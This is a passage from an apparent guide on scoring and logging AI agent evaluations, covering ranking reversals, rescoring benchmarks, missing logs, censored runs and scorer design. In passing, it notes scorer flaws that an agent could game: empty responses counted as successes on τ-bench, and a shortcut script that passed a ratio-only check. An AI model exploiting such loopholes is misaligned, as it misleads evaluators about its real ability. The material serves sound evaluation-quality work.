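| Correct payments, of 60 | 57 (95%) | 45 (75%) |
| Correct refusals, of 40 | 10 (25%) | 38 (95%) |
| Correct overall | 67% | 83% |

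A scorer that checks only whether customers receive the payments they are due ranks A first, while one that covers every request ranks B first. If A's mistakes on requests it should refuse are improper payments, customers with valid claims will like A, but the shop will lose money on most of the other requests.

The overall ranking also depends on the mix of requests. If a share p of requests should be paid, A's expected score is 0.25 + 0.70p and B's is 0.95 − 0.20p. The two are equal when p is about 78%. If 90% of requests should be paid, A would lead by 88% to 77%.

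Using different scorers within one average can have the same effect. Suppose the shop checks the database for the 60 payments but uses a model judge for the 40 refusals. If the judge passes any polite conversation, as the τ²-bench judge nearly did, both agents may get 40 out of 40 on the refusals. A then scores 97% overall and B scores 85%, so A ranks above B again because the judge is lenient.

Several benchmarks use more than one type of scorer. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which collects results from 30 benchmarks, lists exact matching, scripts and model judges for τ²-bench, and exact matching and model judges for MathArena, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The average score on such a benchmark can rise because the agent got better at the tasks with the more lenient scorer, or because a new version of the benchmark has more of those tasks.

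But a large change in scores doesn't always change the ranking. Krsteski and colleagues rescored runs from the three benchmarks in their collection that record several checks per task. On HarveyAI-Lab, a set of legal tasks, agents passed every check in only 0.2% of runs, but passed 29.3% of checks on average. The two measures still ranked the agents almost identically on all three benchmarks, with rank correlations between 0.975 and 1.000 (1 means the same order). Only 5 to 18 agents ran on each benchmark, so this evidence is limited.

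The measures in that comparison combined the same checks in different ways. In the shop example, the narrow scorer leaves out a whole kind of request, and the two agents have opposite weaknesses. Rankings are probably more likely to reverse in cases like the shop example, or when two agents' scores are close.

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) also found reversals on real benchmarks. Changing only the scoring rules, with the agents' outputs kept fixed, moved scores by up to 20.9 percentage points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on τ-bench.

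### When someone revises the scorer

When a benchmark's scorer changes between versions, two scores on the same leaderboard may have been computed under different rules. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) rescored saved τ²-bench runs with several versions of the benchmark's code.

One release corrected the scoring of banking tasks. In the runs that Liu compared directly, no pass became a fail. The correction still reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs of agents on the leaderboard and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A correction that only adds passes can change a ranking if the old fault affected some agents more than others.

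Another release changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. When Liu rescored 800 saved runs with it, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Many of these changes cancelled out in the models' average scores, which moved by between −7 and +2.5 points, but GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

Rescoring can also produce badly wrong scores. For four files of telecom runs, the software did not detect how the original evaluation had worked and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The software printed warnings about individual calls but still finished and reported a result.

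Other revisions change the scores much more than the ranking. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Correcting them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, but the rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.958. Someone comparing a new score with an old one could mistake the correction for progress.

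Removing tasks can have the opposite effect. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench drops tasks that have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between agents. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, including 20 that every agent passes. If the benchmark removes those 20, the agent's score falls from 70% to 62.5% (50 of 80), even though the agent hasn't changed.

### Does a change in score come from the agent?

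Flynt argues that because GroundEval's scores are deterministic, any change in score between model versions comes from the agent's behaviour and not from variation in the scorer. This is true in the narrow sense that two logs must differ if they get different scores with the same scorer, reference and settings. But logs can differ even if nobody has changed the agent.

Much of the difference may come from chance. In an experiment in *WatchPoint* (2026), a web-development agent received simulated feedback only after its first attempt at a task had failed, so its first-attempt results should have matched those of the same agent without feedback. Even at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore warn that an improvement of two or three points, measured with one run per task, may be noise.

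The environment can also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. The same agent might therefore score higher on faster machines.

The software that records runs and starts the scorer can also affect the result. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran nine models on τ-bench airline tasks, using both a general-purpose scaffold and one built for the benchmark. On the 41 tasks that required the agent to use the database, the general-purpose scaffold trailed by 13 points. Liu found that the software started the scorer only if a conversation ended in certain ways. Conversations run with the general-purpose scaffold often ended in other ways, so the software scored only 51% of them and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu scored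 the unscored runs from their logs, the general-purpose scaffold's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, the same as the other scaffold's.

The records also mixed reference actions with the agent's own. The scorer replayed the reference actions to calculate the correct final state, and the software stored them in the same list. Liu found reference actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. A process scorer that read those records could credit an agent with steps it never took. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed both problems and added warnings, but did not correct the published scores.

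Two teams could also get different scores from the same agent and the same deterministic scorer if they treat crashed runs differently. If an agent passes 60 of 100 runs and 10 others crash, its score is 60% when crashes count as failures and 67% when the software excludes them. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents, and none reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main score.

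### Scoring old and new logs with both scorers

A team that has changed both its agent and its scorer can separate the two effects if it kept its logs. Suppose the old agent scored 60 out of 100 under the old scorer, and the new agent scores 70 under the new one. The team applies each scorer to both sets of logs:

| | Old scorer | New scorer | Effect of changing the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent's logs | 60 | 68 | +8 |
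| New agent's logs | 63 | 70 | +7 |
| Effect of changing the agent | +3 | +2 | |

Most of the 10-point rise in the score comes from the scorer, whichever change we make first. If we change the agent first, 3 points come from the agent and 7 from the scorer (60 → 63 → 70). If we change the scorer first, 2 points come from the agent and 8 from the scorer (60 → 68 → 70).

The split depends on the order because changing the scorer affects the old and new runs by different amounts. For example, the old scorer may have rejected correct refunds whenever the agent wrote "60.00" instead of "60", which happened in 8 of the old runs and 7 of the new ones. That difference of one run counts as agent improvement under the old scorer but not under the new one. If the new scorer is right about these runs, 2 points is the better estimate of how much the agent improved. A team with no reason to prefer either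 scorer could average the two splits, attributing 2.5 points to the agent and 7.5 to the scorer.

The agent's share is also much less certain than the scorer's. The scorer's effect is exact for these logs because both rules were applied to the same runs. Measuring the agent's effect requires comparing different runs, which vary by chance. With 100 independent runs per version, the standard error of the difference between 60 and 63 is nearly 7 points, so the team has little evidence that the new agent is better.

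Before trusting the table, the team should check that the old scorer, rerun on the old logs, still produces the recorded score. It should also list the individual verdicts that changed, since a net rise of 8 could come from 8 new passes, or from 20 new passes and 12 new failures. Liu recommends publishing this list with every rescoring and giving the scorer's version beside each score.

The same method can separate the effects of two changes within the scorer. Liu combined old and new scoring code with old and new task data for the τ²-bench banking tasks, and found that the whole difference in results came from the code.

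Rescoring can't show whether differences between the logs come from the agent or the environment. If the new agent also ran on faster machines, its gain of 2 or 3 points could come from the machines. To find out, the team would have to run the old agent on the faster machines, preferably several times, and compare those runs with the new agent's.

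## What incomplete logs hide

Rescoring an old run and finding the cause of its failure both depend on what the log contains. A log can lack anything from one field to the whole run, and different gaps hide different things:

| What is missing | Example from the refund task | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| A field | The log has the agent's calls but not the text it received | Whether the agent misread the policy or never saw the relevant part |
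| Part of a field | The log keeps only the start of the policy, or a summary | Whether the policy limited the fee to mattresses |
| The model's reasoning | The provider returns the refund call without the reasoning behind it | Why the agent chose 50 dollars |
| A step | A network fault drops the call that read the policy | Whether the agent read the policy before paying |
| The end of the run | The harness stops the agent after 30 steps | Whether the agent would have issued the refund |
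| The whole run | The machine crashes before saving anything | Whether the run failed at all |

When an agent gives no answer, the software sometimes records a default value that looks like the agent's decision. In the simulated supply chain of *MANGO Arena* (2026), language models run companies that order stock, and the software recorded an order of zero whenever a call returned no valid answer. In the first round, 22 of 288 calls to a DeepSeek model failed, as did 8 calls to GPT-6 Luna. Luna had hit a limit of 20 requests a minute, and its failures stopped once the software stayed within that limit. DeepSeek still failed seven times in the second round, each time because it used all 12,000 of its output tokens on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer. In the order book, both problems look the same as a decision to order nothing. The paper recommends reporting "never decided" as a separate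 number.

### Why it matters which runs are missing

Suppose an agent attempts 200 refunds and gets 140 right, or 70%. If a disk fault deletes 40 logs at random, the other 160 will contain about 112 successes, which is still 70%. The smaller sample makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Now suppose the logging software crashes whenever the refund tool times out, which happens in 30 of the 60 failed runs. The 170 surviving logs contain 140 successes, so the pass rate appears to be 82% instead of 70%. This fault deletes fewer logs than the first but distorts the pass rate more, and a larger test would not correct the error. The surviving logs also contain no timeouts, so that cause of failure is completely hidden.

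Evaluators often lose enough runs for the losses to matter. When Buchanan and colleagues analysed why agents failed on Terminal-Bench, they first removed roughly 27% of the trials as infrastructure failures, such as sandbox crashes and interruptions at the model's provider. Removing these trials is reasonable if the failures were random. But a sandbox can crash because the agent used up its memory, and removing that run makes the agent look better than it is.

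Even when few scores are missing overall, the loss can be very uneven across combinations of model and harness. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents gather enough evidence before they act. In one of its experiments, infrastructure failures left 194 of 1,980 planned runs without a score. Six of the ten combinations had no missing scores. The two that used a Qwen model each had complete results for only one of 33 base tasks, so the researchers reported no accuracy for them.

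Rules for excluding faulty runs can cause the same bias. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) describes an experiment on log loss that excludes any run with an empty log file. An empty file may result from extreme loss, so this rule can remove the worst cases. The experiment's plan therefore requires a second coverage figure that counts every excluded run as not covered.

### Faults with a known origin

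A log can show that a run failed without showing where the failure began. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) measures this difference by planting faults in simulated runs and then removing parts of the logs.

In each run, a pipeline of components, such as a planner, a memory and a tool caller, has to update one ticket, document or order. The components pass along a reference to the record, and a registry later uses it to look up the record. To plant a fault, the program makes one component choose a valid reference to the wrong record. Several steps later, the pipeline looks up the reference, a tool successfully updates the wrong record, and a final check finds the mismatch. Similarly, a refund agent might note down "the customer's latest order" instead of "the order in the message", and refund the wrong order much later.

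Of the dataset's 312 runs, 96 have no fault and the other 216 form 108 pairs. The two runs in a pair have the same task and final symptom, but the wrong reference enters at different components. Zhu and Pu prepared six views of each run and asked five models whether it had failed and at which step the fault began. The table gives the range across the models. F1 combines the share of faults a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

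| View of the log | What it keeps | Detection (F1) | Correct origin step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything except the answer labels | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Content redacted | Events, status and links, with the content blanked out | 78.9–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Metadata | Events, status, links, tool names and arguments | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Structural | Events, status and links | 82.7–100% | 0% |
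| OpenTelemetry and OpenInference (two views) | Fields with a direct equivalent in these logging standards | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |

With the metadata view and the two standards-based views, the models detected nearly every failure but almost never found its origin. In between 97.9% and 99.0% of their answers, they identified the downstream symptom instead. A rule that labels every run a failure would get an F1 of 82%, so the lowest detection scores in the table are less impressive than they look.

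A log in either standard may still be able to include the origin. Zhu and Pu kept only the fields with a direct generic equivalent, and OpenInference also has conventions for recording calls to language models. A team that records more under the same standard might do better.

To find out which content mattered, the researchers sorted the log fields into seven groups and removed one group at a time, using 144 of the faulty runs and 72 clean ones. With nothing removed, the five models found between 40.3% and 100% of the faults' origins. Without decision content, meaning the reference that a component chose, all five found none. Without provenance, which includes the registry of what each reference points to, the models found between 9.0% and 66.0%. They also found none when the log contained only tool and state data, the final check, and error statuses.

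The score of zero for decision content is partly due to the experiment's design. The two runs in a pair differ only in where the wrong reference entered, so blanking out the references makes their logs identical, byte for byte. Zhu and Pu confirmed this for all 108 pairs. Any fixed rule must therefore give both runs the same answer, which can be right for at most one of them, so its accuracy can't exceed 50%. The models scored below that limit because 98.1% of their answers named the step where the pipeline looked up the reference, which is never the origin.

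A longer log didn't always help. Qwen 3.7 Max found 40.3% of the origins from the full log, but at least 86.1% when given only four groups of information: who acted, what they decided, provenance and the final check. The full log includes all four, but its extra detail about later steps can lead a model to mistake a symptom for the origin.

### Naming a cause when the log fits two

The identical pairs also test whether a model recognises that it can't know the answer. If two runs with different origins produce the same log, the origin is not identifiable from the log, so the correct response is "insufficient evidence". A model that names an origin anyway can be right only by luck.

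Zhu and Pu told the models to abstain in such cases. When the ambiguous log contained little information, none of the models named a cause. When it contained a lot, most of them did:

| Model | Named a cause anyway | After an instruction to rule out alternatives | Abstained when the log did identify the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% → 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% → 34.0% |
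| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% → 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% → 0% |

Several of the models seem to judge a log by how full it looks rather than by whether it has enough information to tell one possible origin of the failure from another. This is a problem for anyone who uses a model to diagnose real failures, because most of those logs are long and nobody has marked the ambiguous ones.

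The main results all come from one synthetic generator and one kind of fault. Zhu and Pu reproduced them on another 216 runs, but made those with the same generator. They also tried a second kind of fault, in which a component accepts evidence it should have checked. In the 25 runs with this fault, GPT-5.6 Sol found the origin in 92% with the full log and in none when the log left out decision content.

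In both kinds, the fault is a bad decision, so a log without decisions could not show it. Real failures are more varied. For example, if a refund fails because the payment service timed out, the origin is in the tool results, and a log that kept those but dropped the agent's decisions might be enough to find it.

### Missing information in real failures

TraceElephant is a collection of 220 real failed runs from three agent systems, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built to study the effect of fuller logs. Their logs record everything each component received as well as everything it produced. Experts labelled the responsible component and the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. (If a later component had the job of catching an error and missed it, the label goes to that component.)

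A language model that could search the logs then tried to find both:

| Log | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata about the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Removing both cut step accuracy by more than two-fifths but component accuracy by less than a fifth. A reader can often guess the responsible component from its role, but finding the exact step depends more on the information the component had when it acted.

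For example, if the refund agent deducts the mattress fee from the price of a lamp, a log of outputs shows only the deduction. The input to that step would show whether the policy text was complete or the harness had cut it off before the word "mattresses". Chen and colleagues also examined the 184 failures in Who&When, whose logs contain only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of them. In their view, the main gap is what the model had in front of it when it made each decision, rather than its intermediate reasoning. Developers whose provider hides the reasoning can still record these inputs.

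But better logs solve only part of the problem, since the method still missed 70% of the decisive steps with the full log. On 218 of the same runs, Zhu and Pu's five models found between 9.6% and 24.3% of the decisive steps, and none when Zhu and Pu redacted the content. Removing content therefore also lowers accuracy on real failures, but the models came nowhere near 97% on these even with the content included. Zhu and Pu also shortened each long request in these logs to 3,000 characters, which may have removed some of the evidence.

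At the other extreme, many scorers check only the final answer. *BTS-AgentBench* (Kim and Lee, 2026) measured how much that leaves out. In this benchmark, an agent answers an operator's questions about building sensors, and the operator changes the request during the conversation. A deterministic scorer checks the final answer, the intermediate answers, the tool calls and the evidence the agent cites.

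Of 216 failed runs, 123 had passed the check on the final answer. The final answer alone was enough to identify every failed check in only 14 runs (6.5%). In the other 202, the rest of the log showed at least one fault that could not be seen in the answer, such as a query to the wrong sensor. In one task, the agent has to find the top-ranked sensor for a second month and then check the quality of that sensor's data. The agent checked the right sensor in all 41 passing runs that Kim and Lee examined, but checked a different one in 28 of 40 failing runs.

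Even a complete list of failed checks doesn't explain why the agent chose the wrong sensor. Many of the runs may also have failed for skipping a required step rather than for giving a bad answer. Two reviewers read 31 of the failed runs without seeing the scorer's verdicts, and both considered the answers acceptable in 30 of them. This is weak evidence, because the reviewers applied different standards.

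### Runs that stop early

A censored run is stopped by a limit or a crash before its natural end. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, studied such runs on WebShop, a simulated online shop. They gave 500 tasks to Gemma 4 31B and had it estimate its probability of success at each step, to measure how accurate these estimates were.

Only 163 runs finished with a known outcome. Another 145 reached the limit of 30 steps, and 192 stopped because the software could not parse the model's output. Scoring only the completed runs would drop 47% of the 308 runs that either finished or reached the limit. *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey) presents this loss as one of two reproducible ways a standard evaluation can mislead.

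Dropping these runs biased the sample. They lasted 30 steps, compared with an average of 9.9 for completed runs, probably because many of the tasks were harder. Yet the model's stated confidence was almost the same in both groups. An evaluation of only the completed runs would therefore not show that the model's confidence barely changed when it was stuck.

Adding the stopped runs also requires an assumption about how they would have ended. When Raghu and colleagues treated them all as failures, the score for the model's confidence (after a standard rescaling) improved from −0.816 to −0.657, where 0 is perfect. The score rose without any improvement in the agent, because its rescaled confidence was mostly low and so scored well on runs assumed to be failures.

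The researchers tested this assumption on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Of 2,000 runs, 458 reached a limit of seven steps. The researchers took 100 of these and let the agent continue up to ten times from where it had stopped, which gave usable results for 87 runs. The continuations succeeded 24% of the time on average. About two-thirds of these runs never succeeded, while 23% succeeded in more than half of their continuations.

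The pass rate changes considerably depending on how the 458 stopped runs are counted. Among the 1,529 completed runs, it was 58.3%. Counting all the stopped runs as failures lowers it to 44.8%, and assuming that 24% of them would have succeeded gives 50.4%.

How to count a stopped run depends on what the developer wants to know. If the question is how often the agent answers within seven steps, a stopped run is a failure and no data is missing. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) counts a run that exhausts its budget as an observed failure in this way. If the question is whether the agent could have answered at all, the outcome of a stopped run is unknown. An agent that exceeds a time limit may also have completed the task before it was stopped. When Buchanan and colleagues graded what timed-out agents had left behind, 11.8% of those runs passed.

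The reason a run stopped matters too. A fixed step limit applies equally to every run, so the stop adds no information about the outcome beyond what the log already shows. The parse errors came from the model's mistakes, which are probably more common in runs that were going badly. Raghu and colleagues therefore left those 192 runs out of the main analysis. A monitor that stops runs because they look likely to fail would bias the results for the same reason.

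### How much the lost runs could change

An evaluator can work out the largest possible effect of lost runs on the pass rate without knowing how those runs ended. Suppose a team plans 200 refund runs, of which 120 pass, 50 fail and 30 leave no usable log. The pass rate is 60% (120/200) if all 30 lost runs failed and 75% (150/200) if they all passed, so the true rate for these 200 runs must lie in that range. Leaving out the lost runs gives a single figure of 71% (120/170), which doesn't show the uncertainty.

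The range for causes is wider. Suppose 20 of the 50 logged failures (40%) have cause X, such as a misread policy. If all 30 lost runs also failed, X caused between 20 and 50 of the 80 failures, or between 25% and 62.5%. If some of the lost runs passed, X's share still falls within this range, because both extremes occur when all 30 failed.

With n planned runs, f logged failures and m lost runs, the widths of the two ranges are

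width for the pass rate = m ÷ n

width for the share of a cause = m ÷ (f + m)

Here the two ranges are 15 and 37.5 percentage points wide. A larger test doesn't narrow either range if it loses the same proportion of its runs. The second range also widens as the agent improves. If 160 runs had passed, 10 had failed and 30 had left no log, its width would be 30/40, or 75 points, and the team would know very little about what causes the remaining failures.

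Even wide bounds can settle a comparison. Kim and Lee ran three models three times on each of 89 building tasks, and some runs ended without a verdict:

| Model | Pass | Fail | No verdict | Possible pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 238 | 21 | 8 | 89.1–92.1% |
| GPT | 229 | 30 | 8 | 85.8–88.8% |
| Gemini | 138 | 88 | 41 | 51.7–67.0% |

Opus has a higher pass rate than GPT whatever the missing verdicts would have been, although the difference could be due to chance. GPT solved 76 tasks in all three attempts and Opus solved at most 72, so the missing verdicts can't change which model leads on that measure either.

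### Assumptions that narrow the range

The strongest assumption is that the lost runs resemble the logged ones. The team could then use 71% for the pass rate and 40% for cause X, with the usual allowance for chance. The assumption is wrong if failing runs are more likely to be lost.

Weaker assumptions narrow the range less but are easier to defend. Long or troubled runs are more likely to crash, so the team may assume that the lost runs passed no more often than the logged ones. The pass rate is then between 60% and 71%. If a provider's outage destroyed 18 of the 30 lost runs, and the team had scheduled tasks at random, it can reasonably exclude those 18. The range is then 120/182 to 132/182, or 66% to 73%.

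A partial log can also rule out a cause. Suppose 10 of the 30 lost runs crashed before the agent received the policy, so they can't have failed because the agent misread it. The largest possible share for misreading is then (20 + 20)/80, or 50%, instead of 62.5%.

When an infrastructure failure interrupts a task, rerunning it is often better than assuming a result. AGIBenchmark reruns such episodes first and calculates both bounds only if the rerun can't be scored either. But if the agent itself caused the crash, repeating the task until a run completes would hide a real failure.

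*SpatialBench* (2025), which tests agents on biological data, counts crashed, timed-out and missing runs as failures and describes this as conservative. This gives the lowest possible pass rate for a single agent, but it isn't conservative when comparing agents. If an outage affects only one of two agents, that agent will look worse for a reason unrelated to its ability.

### When to return "cannot tell"

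A scorer also needs a rule for gaps within a log. One that looks for a policy call before each refund will fail any run whose log has lost that call, even if the agent read the policy. A better rule is to return a verdict only if every run that fits the log would get the same one. For "policy before payment", that gives:

| What the log contains | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A refund at step 1, then a gap | Fail |
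| The order lookup at step 1, the policy at step 2, a gap, and a refund at step 5 | Pass |
| A gap from step 1 to step 3, then a refund at step 4 | Cannot tell |

In the first two rows, nothing missing from the log could change the verdict. In the third, the agent may or may not have read the policy during the missing steps. The scorer should also report which steps or fields it needed, so the developer can fix the logging.

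The same rule applies to causes. If a log fits both a misread policy and a policy the harness cut off, the scorer should return both possibilities instead of choosing the more common one. A deterministic scorer can do this reliably because its author can list the fields each verdict requires. A model judge may name one cause anyway, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max did every time on the ambiguous, detailed logs.

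A scorer that always abstains never names a wrong origin, so evaluators need to report how often a scorer abstains and how often it should have answered. Zhu and Pu combine the two by counting correct origins on answerable logs and correct abstentions on ambiguous ones. The instruction to rule out alternatives raised this measure from 74.1% to 86.1% for GPT-5.5, but only from 74.7% to 75.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which began abstaining too often on answerable logs. The instruction lowered the measure from 38.0% to 25.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which still named an origin for every detailed ambiguous log.

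### What a log should record

Most of the gaps described above are cheap to prevent and hard to repair afterwards. A useful log of agent runs contains:

- **A list of all planned runs.** Without one, nobody can tell how many runs are missing. AGIBenchmark checks its summaries against a list of 1,080 planned episodes and distinguishes failed, terminated and never-started ones.
- **The reason each run stopped**, with separate values for the agent finishing, a limit, a parse error and an infrastructure fault.
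- **The scorer's status, separately from the score.** *Relic* (2026) records whether a run completed, whether the scorer worked and whether the measure applied at all, so a broken scorer does not look like a failed agent.
- **The setup**: the task, the standing instructions, the tools, and the versions of the model, harness and scorer.
- **The complete input to every model call**, after any shortening or summarising by the harness. If the log itself shortens a field, it should mark the cut and give the original length.
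- **Each decision and what it referred to.** "Refund the latest order" is much less useful than the same words with the order number they led to.
- **Every tool call** with its arguments, full result and status, and the state of the environment before and after the run.
- **Links from evidence to calls.** Kim and Lee could usually see which sensor an agent cited, but not always which call had produced the figure.

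Complete logs can conflict with privacy, since a refund agent's input contains customers' names and orders. Blanking out that content removes the evidence that the models in Zhu and Pu's tests needed. Replacing each name and order number with a consistent code would protect customers better than keeping the raw log, and would still show that the agent looked up one order and refunded another.

Sometimes the log is gone altogether, for example after someone has pasted an agent's report into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partial remedy for systems of several agents. As each agent writes, the software slightly shifts the agent's word choice in a pattern set by a secret key. An auditor who holds the keys can later tell from the text alone which agent wrote each passage. Developers have to build this in before the run, and it can identify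 which agent wrote a mistake but not why.

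## How to choose scorers

A team that runs a refund agent has several decisions to make about it, and each one needs something different from a score:

| Decision | What the score has to do | Suitable scorer for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two agents is better? | Separate them by more than chance | Final-state check on requests of mixed difficulty |
| Did an update break anything? | Stay near 100% until something breaks | The same check on requests the agent already handles |
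| Does the agent obey the rules? | Fail a run that breaks a rule, even if the customer gets the right amount | Rules about permissions and the order of calls |
| Is it ready for customers? | Predict how often it will go wrong, and how badly | Success in several attempts out of several, with limits on serious errors |
| Why did it fail? | Differ when the causes differ | Several checks, reported separately |

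One scorer seldom serves all five decisions. The first two can share a scorer, but they need different tasks. Anthropic recommends that tests of new abilities start at a low pass rate and that regression tests stay close to 100%. One reason is that chance affects a pass rate near 100% less. On 100 tasks, the standard error is 5 points for an agent that usually passes 50% and 1.4 points for one that usually passes 98%. A fall of 5 points could easily be chance for the first agent but is a clear warning for the second. However, tasks that every agent passes can't be used to rank the agents.

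Showing that an agent is ready for use takes more than a good average score. Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on draft US guidelines for automated benchmarks, calls accuracy a necessary but insufficient objective. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which published the draft, also accepts that such benchmarks cannot meet every objective. Rare errors take many runs to rule out. An agent that pays an improper refund 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of making no improper refunds in 300 runs, so a shop needs about 300 runs without one before it can claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

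### A procedure

1. Write down the claim that the score should support.
2. List the runs that must get different scores and the runs that must get the same score.
3. Check that the log holds the fields needed to tell them apart.
4. Choose the simplest scorer that draws those distinctions.
5. Test it on known good runs, known bad runs, and unusual runs that are valid.
6. Compare its verdicts with human labels on a random sample.
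7. Report false passes and false fails separately.
8. Freeze the scorer and keep the logs.

People often start at step 4, but nobody can tell which runs a scorer should separate without reading some first. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, complain that evaluation tools push users toward generic metrics before they have looked at their data. Their complaint is based on their impressions from advising more than 50 companies rather than on measurement, but it fits the collisions described earlier.

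For the refund agent, the claim might be that, with this model and harness, it refunds the right order and amount for at least 95% of requests like last month's. The claim should name the harness because changing it can change the result a lot. PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in which accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points when the evaluators kept the OpenAI model but changed the harness. The gap shrank when the agents had more time.

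Step 2 means describing success without specifying how the agent should achieve it. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a set of 555 business tasks, each workflow specifies its intended and prohibited effects. The benchmark includes a reference agent, but other agents don't have to work the same way. For order 17, the intended effect is a refund of 60 dollars to the original card. The prohibited effects include refunds on other orders and changes to the customer's details.

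The list should also include requests the agent must refuse. A refund agent tuned only on valid requests could learn to approve every refund. When Anthropic tested web search in its own product, it found that it needed questions where the model should search and questions where it shouldn't, because testing only the first kind can produce a model that searches for almost everything.

For step 4, Vercel's *Agents are users, so your software needs evals* (2026) suggests starting from the problem you want to catch and picking the cheapest kind of test that can catch it. An ordinary software test, without a model, can check that the refund tool rejects negative amounts. Checking whether the agent handles a whole request correctly requires a full run and a look at the result. In Vercel's example, an agent orders a hot latte for someone who asked for an iced one, and a search for errors finds nothing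 because every call succeeds.

### Four checks for the refund agent

The team could begin with four deterministic checks:

- The final-state check compares the final database with the expected one and lists the fields that differ.
- The eligibility check works out from the order record and the policy how much the customer is due, then compares this with what the agent paid on the requested order.
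- The wrong-order check looks for refunds on any other order.
- The tool-error flag records whether a refund call returned an error.

Before using them on real runs, the team can write out what each check should return for some runs whose story it knows:

| Run on order 17 | Final state | Paid / due | Other order refunded? | Tool error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund | Pass | 60 / 60 | No | No |
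| Four lookups, then a correct refund | Pass | 60 / 60 | No | No |
| Refund call fails, and a retry succeeds | Pass | 60 / 60 | No | Yes |
| Correct refund, policy read afterwards | Pass | 60 / 60 | No | No |
| Refund on order 71 instead | Fail | 0 / 60 | Yes | No |
| Mattress fee applied to the lamp | Fail | 50 / 60 | No | No |
| Refund tool times out | Fail | 0 / 60 | No | Yes |
| Agent refuses a valid request | Fail | 0 / 60 | No | No |
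| Correct refund, wrong expected database | Fail | 60 / 60 | No | No |
| Correct refund, customer's address also changed | Fail | 60 / 60 | No | No |

The four causes of the 100 failed refunds described earlier (wrong order, misread policy, tool error, wrong expected database) now each give a different result. The eligibility check can expose a wrong expected database because it doesn't use that database. But the check still depends on someone's reading of the policy, so it should be written by a different person from whoever wrote the expected database. Otherwise, both may contain the same mistake.

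The last two rows still look alike in the table, but they can be distinguished by the list of differing fields, which includes the refund amount in one case and the address in the other. The retry row is a reason not to fail runs on the tool-error flag alone. The run where the agent read the policy too late looks just like a correct one, so if the team's claim covers whether the agent follows the shop's procedure, the team also needs the ordering rule.

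Some questions remain after all four checks. If the agent pays 50 dollars instead of 60, someone has to read the model's input to see whether it contained the whole policy. To learn whether clearer wording would prevent the mistake, the team has to restart the agent from just before the decision, with the old wording and with the new, and compare success rates. A timeout with valid arguments points to the payment service, while an error caused by a missing order number points to the agent or its instructions. Someone also has to read refusals, since the agent may have misjudged the delivery date or misunderstood the request. The four checks don't cover the reply, so an agent that pays 60 dollars but tells the customer it paid 50 would pass.

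### Testing a scorer before trusting it

The Hugging Face guide *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman, 2026) advises builders to reuse existing tasks and tools and put their own effort into domain expertise and validation. Its worked example is an agent that analyses graphene spectra for a physics lab. According to PyTorchKR, the agent has to fit curves to the peaks in each spectrum and report a ratio that indicates defects. A script that read off the peak heights without fitting any curves got the expected ratio on all eight tasks. A scorer that checked only the ratio would have given the script full marks, so Ghosh and colleagues added a check on the fitted values.

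Their logs also showed two kinds of failure that the score did not distinguish. Of 13 failures by the model gpt-oss-120b, 11 had no result file and only two had a bad fit. Checking that the file exists takes almost no effort and would have separated the two problems.

An agent that does nothing is another useful known bad case. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Narayanan, Zaharia and colleagues) reports that τ-bench counts empty responses as successes. If 40 of a shop's 100 test requests should be refused, an agent that never acts leaves the database in the correct state for all 40 and scores 40%. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) recommends such control submissions as a routine quality check.

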